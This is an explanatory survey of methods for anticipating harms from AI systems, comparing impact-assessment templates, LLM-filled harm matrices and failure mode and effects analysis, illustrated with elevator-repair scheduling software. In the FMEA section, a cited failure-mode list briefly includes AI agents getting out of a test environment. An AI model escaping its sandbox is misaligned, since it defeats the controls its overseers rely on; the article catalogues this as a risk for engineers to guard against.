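# Finding harms from AI systems: exhaustive lists, hazard analysis and selected severe scenarios

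## What does a team look for when it looks for harms from an AI system?

In harm identification, a team works out whom an AI system could hurt, and how, before releasing it. Testing depends on this work because developers mostly write tests for problems that somebody has already thought of. Companies have borrowed methods from older fields, including forms to fill in from corporate compliance, hazard analysis from safety engineering, and the idea of telling developers a story from design and communication research. What one industry calls an accident, another calls a mishap or an adverse event, so we need to define the terms before comparing the methods.

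### Harm, hazard and cause

*Harm* is damage to a person, group, organisation or society, including injury, unfair treatment and loss of access to something people need. A *stakeholder* is anyone who uses the system or is affected by it, directly or indirectly. In Microsoft's *Harms modeling*, an online guide for developers, teams may also count places, such as historic buildings, as stakeholders.

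Safety engineers use the related idea of a *loss*, an outcome that some stakeholder finds unacceptable and that the analysis aims to prevent. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for one method of hazard analysis, lists deaths, injuries, pollution, failed missions, leaked information and damaged reputations as losses. Someone, such as management, regulators or customers, has to choose the losses before the analysis begins, and even a careful analysis will not cover a harm they leave out. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025), a paper on software that contains machine learning, extends the list to discriminatory service and political polarisation.

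An example from Leveson and Thomas shows how the other terms fit together. Moisture gets into a metal tank and corrodes it. The corrosion weakens the metal until the tank bursts at some operating pressure and the fragments injure a worker. The injury is the harm, and it is also a loss if the plant's owner has resolved to prevent injuries. The *hazard* is the state just before the burst, when the tank is under more pressure than its walls can hold. Moisture and corrosion are *causes* of that state. The worker's position is an outside condition that determines whether the burst hurts anyone. More generally, a hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under bad enough outside conditions.

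The middle term, the hazard, is useful because it marks the point where the designers still have some control. Engineers at a nuclear plant cannot control the wind that would carry radioactive material towards a city, and they may have had no say in where the city is, but they can prevent the release. Leveson and Thomas also rule out two kinds of entry that beginners often list as hazards. "Brake failure" is a cause, and a team that starts from it easily overlooks the other ways in which a car can fail to stop. "Aircraft in flight" precedes every mid-air collision, but designers cannot eliminate it because aircraft are built to fly.

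*Severity* is how bad a harm is if it happens, and *likelihood* is how probable it is. *Definitions*, a chapter of safety-engineering terms, gives severity in agreed units, such as deaths, serious injuries or the cost of a clean-up, and defines *risk* as the expected severity of harm. Expected severity is the sum of each possible outcome's severity multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of injuring ten people therefore carries the same risk as a one-in-a-hundred chance of injuring one, because both equal 0.01 expected injuries.

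The sum requires probabilities, which are hard to estimate well for software. Engineers can measure the rate of corrosion across many tanks, but a program with a design mistake repeats it every time the triggering input occurs, and people do not fail at fixed rates either. Even for hardware, the estimates can be badly wrong. Leveson and Thomas cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected one venting incident in ten million flight hours; two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Leveson and Thomas therefore set no minimum probability in their definition of a hazard, which covers any state that would lead to a loss under some set of outside conditions.

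### The elevator system

We can compare the methods by trying them all on one modest system, software that decides which elevators get repaired first.

Such software is a tool for predictive maintenance, which uses data to step in before a machine breaks down. Under the older, preventive approach, a company services its machines at set intervals, as *An Attribute Oriented Induction based Methodology for Data Driven Predictive Maintenance* (2019) describes. *Low-Data Predictive Maintenance of Railway Station Doors and Elevators* (2026) shows how predictive maintenance can work without new sensors. Its method estimates each elevator's use from passenger traffic, then uses that estimate to calculate probabilities that the elevator needs maintenance. In a simulated station, the resulting plan matched maintenance to need better than a calendar-based plan did.

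Suppose a property company with several dozen office buildings installs a model of this kind. Its purpose is to prevent as many breakdowns as possible with a limited number of technicians. Its input is usage data logged by each elevator's controller: trips, door openings and hours in motion. Its output is a priority for each elevator, which the software uses to sort the open repair jobs. A human scheduler sees the ranked list each morning, assigns technicians to jobs, and can change the order. Riders who find an elevator out of service report it to their building's front desk.

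The scheduler, the technicians and the front-desk staff work with the system's results. Most of the people who ride the elevators don't know the system exists. They include employees, visitors and couriers, and some of them cannot use the stairs. The company pays for the repairs and is responsible for the condition of its buildings.

The example is adapted from *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on responsible AI (RAI) that opens with a short story, written by a language model, about elevator software that fails a disabled employee. The version above adds a human scheduler so that it also raises questions about human oversight. The software is a useful example because it is dull. It has nothing to do with hiring, credit or policing, the fields that developers have learned from news coverage to associate with biased algorithms, so a busy engineer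 could easily conclude that there are no harms to look for.

### Impact assessments

An *impact assessment* is a document in which a team describes its system, names the people the system affects, lists the possible harms and says what it plans to do about them. Reviewers then approve it or send it back. Much research on finding harms feeds into such forms, and Nahar and colleagues modelled their tool on Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022).

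The template begins with the system's purpose, its features and the places where it will run. For every intended use, the team fills in a table with columns for stakeholders, potential benefits and potential harms. Under three fairness goals, the team has to say whether some demographic groups might get worse service, whether the system affects who receives resources or opportunities, and whether its outputs might stereotype, demean or erase anyone. Later questions cover predictable failures, misuse and data. At the end, the team copies all the harms into one table, writes initial ideas for mitigation beside them, and collects signatures.

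The companion *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (Microsoft, 2022) provides prompts to help teams fill in the table. Ten of them help identify stakeholders, including end users, malicious actors, bystanders and regulators. The guide's worked example is a system that predicts how long patients will stay in hospital, so that staff can allocate beds. Patients with low incomes may have a record of short stays because they could not afford longer ones. A model trained on that record may predict short stays for them even when they are severely ill, which could leave them without a bed.

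In its *Responsible AI Standard*, Microsoft (2022) requires teams to complete the assessment early, typically while defining the product, and to have it reviewed before development starts. They must update it at least once a year and for every new intended use and release stage. Organisations outside Microsoft also use the form. Callaghan Innovation's *Microsoft Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* is a copy completed for GovGPT, a public pilot in New Zealand. Microsoft's *RAI Assessment Template*, a separate form, carries a notice that the assessment cannot certify the complete safety or fairness of a system.

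### Three ways to search

*Exhaustive enumeration* means generating as many distinct harms as possible, usually by crossing a list of stakeholders with a list of harm types or faulty behaviours. Ten stakeholders and eight types of harm make a grid of eighty boxes, and the team asks what could go in each one. The practice of listing stakeholders comes from impact assessments, and the types come from harm taxonomies, which are sorted lists of harms. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, with bias under malfunctions and privacy under systemic risks. A grid is useful because it leads people to combinations that nobody would have raised in a meeting. For the elevators, one box might pair couriers with loss of access.

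*Hazard analysis* is a structured procedure for finding hazards and their causes, and it requires some knowledge of how the system works. An analyst of the elevator software would want to know what the controllers log, what the scheduler sees on the screen, and how anyone finds out that a repair has failed. Hong and colleagues trace the techniques of safety engineering back to the 1950s. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst examines how each part or step can fail and what follows. In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the subject of Leveson and Thomas's handbook, the analyst looks for unsafe decisions and missing feedback in the way a system is controlled. STPA is the younger method. Nancy Leveson has promoted it partly out of impatience with the older ones, and her slide deck *STAMP Intro* (2019) put the age of the tools then in use at 40 to 65 years.

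The third approach gives developers *a few selected severe scenarios*. A harm scenario is a short account of how a particular system harms particular people. The approach draws on design fiction, the practice of inventing stories about a product to think through its consequences, and on research into what makes people notice and remember a message. Researchers had turned design fiction into an ethics game for product teams by 2019. Nahar and colleagues took their criteria from *Made to Stick*, Chip and Dan Heath's book on memorable ideas. They use the term *sticky story* for a generated scenario designed to be concrete, severe, surprising, diverse and relevant to the developer's own system. Their software generates many candidates and shows the developer two.

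### Coverage, persuasiveness and time

The three approaches have different aims, so a fair comparison needs more than one standard. *Coverage* is the share of the harms that matter which an analysis has found. It is hard to measure because nobody has a full list of those harms. *Persuasiveness* is whether the people who could change the system take a finding seriously enough to act on it. The third standard is the resources an analysis uses, the most important being the *time and attention of practitioners*, since computing has become cheap.

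A language model can list hazards quickly and for little money, but reviewing the list can take many hours. Hong and colleagues applied a modified STPA to a simple app that recommends hiking trails and had a language model do much of the listing. They derived 145 losses from 20 stakeholders, and 1,159 hazards from those losses. The model listed the hazards in a few minutes for less than two dollars, but a developer who spent one minute on each would need more than nineteen hours. They then merged the list down to 50, which also took a person's time, because someone had to supervise how coarse the merging became. Even 50 is far more than Leveson and Thomas advise. They suggest combining system-level hazards once there are more than about seven to ten, because a longer list is difficult to review and makes it harder to see what is missing.

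Making a form longer does not make it more persuasive either. Nahar and colleagues spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation with an active governance team. When asked about responsible AI concerns in a project, one data scientist immediately said there were none. Another team filled in its templates after the fact to show clients that it had complied. One organisation may not be typical, but this example shows how a process can take up working hours without covering the possible harms or convincing the people who use it.

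Aiming to persuade reduces coverage, since two stories cannot cover what eighty boxes do, and Nahar and colleagues accept this openly. Drama can also make stories less relevant. A language model they used as a judge rated 89% of the sticky stories as relevant to the system in question, compared with 98% of plainer stories from a single prompt. Some of the sticky stories were too theatrical to relate to.

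Time is the hardest of the standards to interpret, because taking longer can be good or bad. In a study with 29 practitioners, those who read sticky stories spent about twice as long on the task as those who read plain ones. The researchers take this as a sign of engagement but concede that extra time can also mean confusion. A project manager might see it as a drawback. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on what it produces, and in this study the slower group also named more new kinds of harm. At least within a single session, close attention to two stories made up for some of the coverage lost by selecting so few.

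## How do methods try to list every possible harm?

The usual grid for listing every possible harm is the *ethical matrix*, which has stakeholders in the rows and ethical concerns or system failures in the columns. Ben Mepham devised it for biotechnology in food production, and Cathy O'Neil and Hanna Gunn proposed it for AI in 2020. People normally fill it in by discussion, which is slow, and the results depend on who takes part. *AHA!* (Anticipating Harms of AI; Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) instead used a language model and paid online workers to fill in the matrix. Several later tools build on *AHA!*.

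### The matrix, step by step

The user starts with a description of one or two sentences. In the hiring example, a tech company wants software that scans résumés and predicts which applicants suit a job. The user also lists problematic behaviours. The two basic ones are false positives, where the software recommends an unqualified applicant, and false negatives, where it rejects a qualified one.

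A language model then proposes stakeholders. The researchers wrote the list for hiring by hand and gave it as an example to GPT-3 (an early OpenAI model), which drew up lists for four other systems. The researchers then corrected those lists. The lists cover more than the software's users. The one for hiring includes the applicant's family and friends, future applicants and the developers.

For each combination of stakeholder and behaviour, the tool writes a *vignette*, a short unfinished story. The reader imagines being the stakeholder, learns what the system has done, and completes a sentence that breaks off at "you may be harmed because". In early trials, crowd workers seemed to engage more deeply when the vignettes addressed them as "you" than when they described a named third person. The vignettes also had to state what happens to the system's output, for example that it goes to an employee's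 manager. Without this detail, both people and the model wrote about ways to misuse the system and neglected the consequences of its errors.

Three crowd workers completed each vignette, and GPT-3 completed it three times. The researchers then sorted these short texts by type of harm.

The number of texts is the number of stakeholders times the number of behaviours times the number of completions per cell. The number of behaviours grows fastest, because each new distinction doubles it. Buçinca and colleagues used four distinctions: whether the error is a false positive or a false negative, whether it is single or repeated, whether it is egregious or of unstated severity, and whether the vignette names a particular harm (such as financial strain). That makes 2⁴ = 16 columns. With 11 stakeholders, the hiring matrix has 176 cells, and six completions per cell make 1,056 texts. One more stakeholder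 would add 96 texts, and a fifth distinction would add 1,056.

### A matrix for the elevators

The elevator software ranks elevators, so a false negative is a failing elevator ranked too low, and a false positive is a sound elevator ranked too high. Four stakeholders and these two behaviours give eight cells, each shown here with one completion.

| Stakeholder | The software ranks a failing elevator too low | The software ranks a sound elevator too high |
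|---|---|---|
| Employee who uses a wheelchair | Cannot reach the office for several days and loses pay | Finds a working elevator closed for inspection and misses a meeting |
| Courier | Carries heavy parcels upstairs and injures their back | Queues for the one elevator left running and falls behind |
| Scheduler | Takes the blame for a breakdown at the bottom of the list | Stops trusting the list and goes back to guesswork |
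| Technician | Gets an emergency call-out at night | Crosses the city to find nothing wrong |

Even this small table is useful. An engineer who thinks of the software as a harmless sorting tool would probably have thought of the night call-out, and perhaps the wasted trip, but the injured courier and the scheduler who takes the blame are less obvious. However, the right-hand column is mostly trivial and takes as long to read as the left. At the scale of *AHA!*, with ten stakeholders, sixteen behaviours and six completions for each combination, the table would contain 960 entries.

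### What the 4,113 texts contained

Buçinca and colleagues applied the method to five systems, one each for hiring, loan applications, removing toxic posts from social media, detecting toxic language in employees' emails, and diagnosing disease from medical records. They collected 4,113 texts. Only 288, or 7%, failed to describe a meaningful harm, mostly because they made no sense in context. Crowd workers wrote 63% of those 288 texts, even though the researchers had already flagged about 40% of the crowd's responses and had the work redone.

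The harms listed also varied with the system, as they should if the method produces more than boilerplate. Those for hiring and loans were mainly *allocational* harms, in which people lose resources or opportunities. There were more legal and reputational harms for the two systems that police language, and more failures of service for diagnosis.

Only some of the distinctions between columns had a detectable effect on the types of harm listed. False positives and false negatives led to different mixes of harm in most scenarios, but not for loans. Naming a harm in the vignette also changed the mix, with a mention of financial strain producing more allocational harms. But the researchers detected no difference between single and repeated errors, or between egregious and unspecified ones. Those two distinctions multiply the grid by four, so a quarter of the cells might have yielded much the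 same spread of harm types. The researchers admit that the test was weak because the wording barely changed. In the social media scenario, the "single" and "repeated" vignettes differed only in whether they said "a post" or "posts".

Crowd workers and GPT-3 found about the same number of harm types per stakeholder, averaging 13.7 and 14.1 respectively for the email scanner. GPT-3 wrote more about poor service, lost opportunities and well-being, while the crowd wrote more about lawsuits, reputations and demeaning portrayals. Together they reached 19.2 types per stakeholder, and the combined set beat either source alone in all five scenarios. Some of that gain may come from volume, since the combined set had six completions per cell and each source alone had three. A fairer test would have compared the combined set with six completions from one source.

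The researchers then interviewed nine people with expertise in responsible AI, seven of them from one large technology company. Each person brainstormed harms for a system unaided, then looked through the generated ones. All nine pointed to generated harms that they found sensible and thought they would have missed. One had forgotten the human content moderators, despite knowing that their job was stressful. Another had not connected a refused loan with mental health.

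The interviewees disagreed about when a team should use such a tool. Some wanted it at the start, because product teams without training begin "from basically zero". Others wanted it only as a check after the team had done its own thinking, because they feared people would paste the output into the form and never "learn to flex this muscle". Buçinca and colleagues side mainly with the second group. They also accept several interviewees' complaint that the tool replaces the work of thinking up harms with the work of reviewing them.

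### Farsight: a tree that the user grows

In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tried to keep people involved by letting them build the list themselves. Their tool is built into the software people use to prototype applications by writing prompts for a language model. These people often don't habitually look for harms. The researchers consulted ten of them during the design, and none of the six without expertise in responsible AI usually considered harms when writing a prompt.

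An alert symbol lights up when a prompt resembles past reports of AI failures. Clicking on it opens a sidebar with related news stories and a few possible uses of the application, sorted into intended uses, high-stakes uses and misuses. Another click opens a tree with a summary of the prompt at its root. The language model generates uses from the summary, then stakeholders for a use, then harms for a stakeholder. The user can edit, delete or add entries, and have the model regenerate everything below a changed entry. The model adds branches only where the user clicks, whereas in a matrix every cell is filled at once. The paper's example tree, for a tool that gives feedback on pupils' essays, has 5 uses, 15 stakeholders and 17 harms.

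In the main study, 42 Google employees first listed harms unaided for a program that shortens emails. They then worked on a toxicity classifier in three groups of 14, each with a different aid: *Farsight*, a "Lite" version without the tree, or a document that combined Microsoft's harms modeling guide with a published harm taxonomy. Finally, they listed harms unaided for a program that summarises articles. *Farsight* users named on average 2.4 more harms in the last task than in the first, and Lite users named 3.0 more. The group with the document did not improve.

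This is better evidence than a count of what a tool generates, because the participants had no tool when they improved. But the last task came directly after the training, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts. The average likelihood and severity of the harms did not change detectably, though the judges agreed only slightly in their ratings. People without the tree did at least as well, so the tree cannot be the reason participants named more harms. It may have affected what they thought about, since its users more often considered indirect stakeholders and harms that follow from other harms.

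When 28 of the participants tried both a version of the tool and the document, they listed about four more harms with the tool. They could adopt harms that the model had written, so the increase doesn't show that they thought of more harms themselves.

Some of the generated entries were far-fetched. The entries for a maths tutor sometimes included scammers using it to explain investment schemes to their victims. Some participants dismissed this as unrealistic, but it gave others ideas. They also disagreed about what counts as harm. In one entry, students who did not use the tutor felt left behind. Some participants considered this important, while others thought the software was not at fault.

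### ExploreGen: listing uses before harms

A harm matrix starts from a specific deployment, but a general technology such as facial recognition has many possible ones. *ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) therefore generates the uses first. The researchers gave GPT-4 a list of 46 domains, 40 from the EU's AI Act and its amendments and 6 from a focus group. They asked it to state each use's domain, purpose and technical capability, who operates the system and whom it affects. GPT-4 produced 138 uses of facial recognition, an average of three per domain. A second prompt sorted them into the Act's risk classes: 10 prohibited, 66 high-risk and 62 limited or low-risk.

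The researchers expected that, without the list of domains, the model would repeat the best-known uses. But with the list, the model has to give a use for every domain, even where there is none. For agriculture, it proposed using facial recognition to detect plant diseases. It labelled 8 of its 138 uses as unlikely, including this one, and the researchers found that such inventions clustered in domains where the technology has little application. Any grid that requires an entry in every box risks the same problem.

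Unlike most such methods, *ExploreGen* has been compared with an outside list. The researchers collected 75 uses of facial recognition from 97 published articles, and the generated list matched 96% of those uses. Their standard for a match was loose, and the figure covers only uses, which are the first step towards identifying harms. They say that they did not aim for an exhaustive list and that full coverage is practically unattainable because each use can have so many contexts.

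The legal labels warrant more caution. Compliance experts agreed with 94.5% of them by majority vote, but they saw the model's label and reasoning before they voted. Agreement among the individual experts was only moderate, and the researchers suspect that some simply accepted the label. The experts disagreed, for example, about finding suspects in video footage for the police. The model classed this use as high-risk, while two experts thought the law should prohibit it and a third thought it belonged in the lowest class.

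*Atlas of AI Risks* (2025), a project to explain AI risks to the public, reused the *ExploreGen* prompts for their variety. People thinking up uses without a tool had produced mostly high-risk ones and barely touched on risks from technical capability or from how people interact with a system.

### AFRIA: from harms to rights

The AI Act also introduces a *fundamental rights impact assessment* for high-risk systems, in which the organisation deploying the system sets out who the system might harm and how the organisation will respond. Zhang, Skoric and Sileno (2024), in *Automating Fundamental Right Impact Assessment*, adapted the matrix for this purpose. They first had to rebuild it, because the code and prompts behind *AHA!* were not public and OpenAI had withdrawn the model it used. Their version, AFRIA, uses GPT-3.5-turbo and no crowd workers, and they published its prompts.

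For the same five systems, AFRIA filled 2,189 cells. The researchers report that 93.7% contained meaningful harms, almost exactly the *AHA!* figure, but this excludes the 9.1% of cells in which the vignette itself had failed. Counting those as failures lowers the share to about 85%. That is still a fair result for a method without human writers, and it suggests that the matrix does not depend on one model. There was less support for the contrast between false positives and false negatives, which made a significant difference in only one of the five scenarios, the removal of toxic posts.

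The model did poorly when it had to name the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights that a given harm affects. Of the usable cells in a sample of 168, only 58.2% contained a right that was correctly named and at stake for that stakeholder. In one case, the model listed biased hiring as a violation of the hiring manager's right to non-discrimination. Writing a plausible story about an unhappy applicant requires only general knowledge, but naming the right involved requires applying a legal category to the correct person, and fluent text can hide a mistake there. Zhang and colleagues counted mislabelled rights as errors because an organisation might use the tool without a lawyer to correct them.

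### What a grid leaves out

A *harm taxonomy* can be used to sort harms that people have already found or to guide the search for them. Buçinca and colleagues built theirs in the first way, by reading the texts and grouping them into more than 50 sub-types under eight headings. *ECHO* (2025), a direct successor, works in the second way. It crosses stakeholders with types of AI bias, presents a vignette for each pair, and has people and language models choose the resulting harms from a multiple-choice list. The answers are easy to compare and count, but nobody can report a harm that is missing from the list.

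*Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025) suggests what general taxonomies of language-model harms can miss by comparing them with interviews with educators and providers of educational technology. Both the taxonomies and the interviewees covered toxic content, bias, privacy violations and false statements. The interviewees added that language-model tools might stunt pupils' learning and social development, increase teachers' workload and reduce their autonomy. A general heading such as "labour impacts" could include the extra workload, but a developer reading it is unlikely to think of a teacher having to check a chatbot's marking.

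The elevator example raises a similar problem. The *AHA!* definition of allocational harm covers finance, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance and social welfare, but not access to the upper floors of a building. A team could classify the stranded wheelchair user's case as poor service, along with every minor malfunction, or as an employment harm if someone thinks of the lost pay.

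Taxonomies can draw on wider sources. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) derives one from Reddit comments, which can reveal new complaints as they arise. The paper calls this a scouting tool and warns that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated.

Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that the matrix also misses harms from software that works as intended, because each column describes an error. For example, if the elevator model correctly predicts that busy elevators will wear out first and technicians go there, someone who depends on a little-used elevator may wait weeks for a repair. The columns don't cover deliberate misuse either. *Farsight* can cover both kinds of harm because its tree starts from uses.

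Near-duplicates are a more mundane problem. The email scanner's 1,000 coded entries covered 12 stakeholders with about 19 types of harm each. That makes some 230 combinations, so each came up more than four times on average. Some of this repetition is useful, since two texts coded as economic harm to the same person may describe different losses, such as a cut in salary and a lost claim to unemployment benefit. But a reviewer has to read both to find out, and at one minute per text, the average of 823 texts per system would take nearly fourteen hours.

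For anyone who has to repair the system, the most serious gap is that a cell describes a harm but not its cause. In the elevator table, the wheelchair user is stranded because the software ranked a failing elevator too low, but the table doesn't explain the low rank. The controller may have logged the wrong data, the model may have misread good data, or the scheduler may have missed a chance to correct the list. Each of these problems needs a different fix, and more completions of the same vignette won't help to identify the right one, because they all start from the error.

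### Breadth as a starting point

Defenders of these tools mostly concede the limits, but reply that the list was never meant to be the final product, since people are supposed to select from the wide range of harms the software generates. Buçinca and colleagues cite research on brainstorming that recommends gathering many ideas before narrowing them down. One of their interviewees, who reviews impact assessments, said that product teams tend to jump to solutions, so it helps to look for harms separately from remedies.

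Some evidence for this reply comes from how people used the generated material. In the study by Wang and colleagues, one participant read suggestions that moderators might use the toxicity classifier to find toxic posts and that hate groups might use it to find recruits. The participant combined these into a harm the model had not listed, in which moderators receive death threats from the groups they censor. *Privy* (2025), a similar tool for privacy risks, had a comparable effect. After reading the model's suggestions about a feature for choosing an audience, a participant pointed out that users might exclude one group and forget that other recipients could pass the material on. Some participants still worried about relying too much on the model's output.

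Later designs rely less on the model. *AI LEGO* (2025) combines a human checklist, organised by stage of development, with a language model that suggests stakeholders and describes their lives. It remains uncertain whether such help leads to better assessments. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) finds plenty of demand for these tools among practitioners but little systematic evaluation of them.

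The reply also assumes that somebody has time to select harms and knows what criteria to use. One interviewee in the *AHA!* study wanted the tool to show how severe each harm was, because product teams have limited resources and must choose which harms to address. Another objected that any score would reflect somebody's values, and asked whose. Buçinca and colleagues advised caution about automating that judgement, which leaves a team with several hundred entries in no particular order.

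## What does failure mode and effects analysis find?

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst works forward from each part's possible failures to their consequences. Unlike a grid of harms, FMEA gives a cause for each entry and an order for dealing with the entries. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), a collection of practices for AI developers, traces the method to a US military procedure of 1949, which Ford introduced to the car industry in the 1970s.

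### The procedure

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied the standard sequence to an image generator:

1. List the functions of the system, or the steps of a process.
2. For each one, list the *failure modes*, meaning the ways in which it can go wrong.
3. Work out the effect of each failure mode and score its severity.
4. Find the cause and score how likely it is to occur.
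5. Identify the controls that would reveal the failure, and score how hard it would be to detect.
6. Multiply the three scores, then choose actions, starting with the highest results.

In the second step, analysts often work through a short list of failure types. A function can stop, work only partly, do too much, get worse over time or do something unintended. For example, a filter for sensitive data can let all of it through, miss some of it or remove harmless data as well.

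The result of the multiplication is the *risk priority number* (RPN):

RPN = severity × occurrence × difficulty of detection

Rismani and colleagues scored each factor from 1 to 10, as the car industry does, so their RPNs could reach 1,000. *Use of failure mode and effects analysis for risk analysis*, a study of how a hospital handles trial drugs, used scales from 1 to 5, for a maximum RPN of 125. On those scales, a failure with a severity of 4, an occurrence of 2 and a detection difficulty of 5 has an RPN of 40. The detection scale can confuse people, because a high score means the failure will probably go unnoticed.

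Teams need to agree on what the scores mean. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) uses an occurrence scale that runs from failure rates below 0.01% to rates above 5%, which it labels "failures inevitable". Even with such definitions, the RPN is only a rough guide to priority, because multiplying ranks can put risks in the wrong order. The drug study therefore flagged for action every failure mode that had the top severity score, whatever its RPN.

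### An FMEA of the elevators

The table below shows four possible rows for the elevator software, with illustrative scores from 1 to 5 for severity (S), occurrence (O) and difficulty of detection (D).

| Step | Failure mode and cause | Effect | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller logs usage | Sends no data because its connection is down | A failing elevator drops off the list and breaks down | 4 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
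| Controller logs usage | Misses half the door openings because a sensor is worn | A failing elevator ranks too low and breaks down | 4 | 2 | 5 | 40 |
| Model sets priorities | Misjudges wear because its training data predate a change of tenants | Technicians visit the wrong elevators for months | 3 | 4 | 4 | 48 |
| Scheduler assigns technicians | Ignores a warning at the top of the list because earlier ones were false alarms | A failing elevator stays in use until it breaks down | 4 | 3 | 3 | 36 |

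The harm grid had one column for a failing elevator ranked too low, and the table splits that column by cause. If the software compared door openings with trips, it could flag the worn sensor. That might lower the detection score from 5 to 2 and the RPN from 40 to 16, although the sensor would wear out just as often. Retraining the model whenever a large tenant moves would make the third failure less frequent. The company could also ask the scheduler to record a reason for passing over a warning.

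The first two rows differ only in detection. A missing signal is easier to notice than a plausible wrong number. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) measured this difference in AI agents that use software tools. The agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked, so some of the 58.8% may have been false alarms. People checking a maintenance list may do better or worse than these agents, but the result supports scoring detection separately from severity.

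### What published analyses have found

Rismani and colleagues wanted to know whether FMEA could reveal social harms without changes to the method. They interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate image generators and held workshops with 15 artists. They did not need details of the model's internal workings. They ran separate analyses of three stages and found 22 failure modes in preparing the training data, 14 in combining the model with its safety filters, and 11 in using the product to plan a film. Each analysis took the lead author 10 to 12 hours, plus time for colleagues' comments.

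Twelve of the 22 failure modes in data preparation had clear social or ethical implications. Some were well known, such as a filter that misses sexual images. One was new as far as the researchers knew. A filter meant to remove non-English text might also discard English words that are new or that only certain social groups use, and the resulting model would work badly for artists from those groups. The analysts found this problem by asking how one routine processing step could do too much or the wrong thing.

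A partial failure can also score higher than a complete one. Filtering sensitive data inadequately had an RPN of 315, compared with 80 for not filtering it at all. A check before training would probably catch a missing filter, but a badly set threshold is more likely and might show up only in the finished model's images.

The effects column was less thorough. One failure mode was an artist choosing images that could harm a particular audience, but the listed effect was that the artist would be dissatisfied with the images. An FMEA can identify a failure but miss the people it harms, particularly when the analyst describes the system from the user's point of view.

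Medical physicists have repeatedly analysed the Radiation Planning Assistant, software that outlines organs and tumours on scans and plans radiotherapy. An early FMEA of one type of plan found 68 failure modes. A later analysis of the wider process found 290, of which 126 were unique to automation. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) added 79 more in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, by having language models suggest candidates, which experts then reviewed and scored.

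Software errors accounted for 40 of the 79, but the three highest-scoring failures were all in people's roles. In the first, staff skip a quality check because they assume that the software or a colleague has done it. The experts gave this a severity of 8, an occurrence of 5 and a detection difficulty of 9, for an RPN of 360 out of 1,000. The other two were responsibility silently passing to someone else and nobody being assigned to check the outlines. Users at two South African centres found these risks plausible, though they had local safeguards against them. *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, a study of automated radiotherapy plans, also cites evidence that user error remains a major failure mode when most of the work is automated. The elevator scheduler should therefore have a separate row.

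Nair and colleagues' list also included biased output for specific ethnic groups. That entry ranked fourth, but its RPN of 105 was below the high-risk threshold of 125. A team that acted only on entries above the threshold would have found this fairness problem but not addressed it.

Developers can also apply FMEA to the process of building a model. *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), from the self-driving truck developer Torc, provides a template already filled in with failure modes and mitigations for each stage of machine-learning development. It divides the process into eleven steps, beginning with requests for data. A follow-up, *The ML FMEA in Action* (2026), draws on practical applications and extends the sequence. Such a template would be a good reminder for the elevator team to check for stale training data, but the team would still have to work out which riders a bad ranking could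 strand.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) has a more general list of twelve failure modes, with typical causes, warning signs and controls. They range from changes in the input data to AI agents that get out of a test environment. The list has no scores, so a team would have to score the failure modes for its own system.

### When no part has failed

Every row in the elevator table starts with something going wrong, so the table, like the harm grid, misses harm from software that works as intended. Suppose few people ride a building's only accessible elevator. The model correctly predicts low usage from accurate trip counts and gives the elevator a low priority. When the elevator breaks down, the scheduler follows the priority list, and an employee who uses a wheelchair cannot reach her desk for two weeks. An analyst checking each part for faults would find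 nothing to enter in the table.

The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* acknowledges that FMEA cannot detect complex, system-level ethical failures. Pan and colleagues describe a milder case, in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No component appears to have failed in isolation, but an analyst could still question the retrieval step, whereas in the elevator case even that step would pass inspection.

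One solution is to define a failure mode as any way of not meeting a requirement. *Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis in the Engineering Design Process* (2021) does this for a smartphone that must have an internet connection at all times, so losing the connection is a failure even if no part is broken. The elevator company could require that people who cannot use the stairs never lose access to their floor for more than a day. Ranking repairs by usage alone would violate this requirement. With a severity of 5, an occurrence of 3 and a detection difficulty of 5, the new row would have an RPN of 75, the highest in the table. However, someone has to think of the requirement first, and to do that they must already have found most of the harm.

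*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) defines a failure mode more broadly, as any way in which a system, its creators, its users or the surrounding social structures bring risk or harm to a stakeholder. This clearly covers the stranded employee. It could also cover the company's decision to hire few technicians, the architect's decision to provide one accessible elevator, and a building code that allowed it, so two teams could apply the definition sensibly and produce very different tables.

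Results can be inconsistent even in narrower analyses. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a UK radiotherapy centre individually scored 34 failure modes on ten-point scales. For 17 of them, the scores for severity, occurrence or detection varied by more than five points. The staff then agreed on scores in a meeting, where they also removed two failure modes and added four.

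Even the number of failure modes depends on how analysts separate one from another. The skipped quality check that Nair and colleagues ranked first resembles an entry in an earlier analysis, "necessary physics QA not performed". They counted theirs as new because its cause was confusion about roles, whereas the cause listed in the earlier entry was excessive trust in automation. Another team might reasonably have counted the two as one failure mode with two causes.

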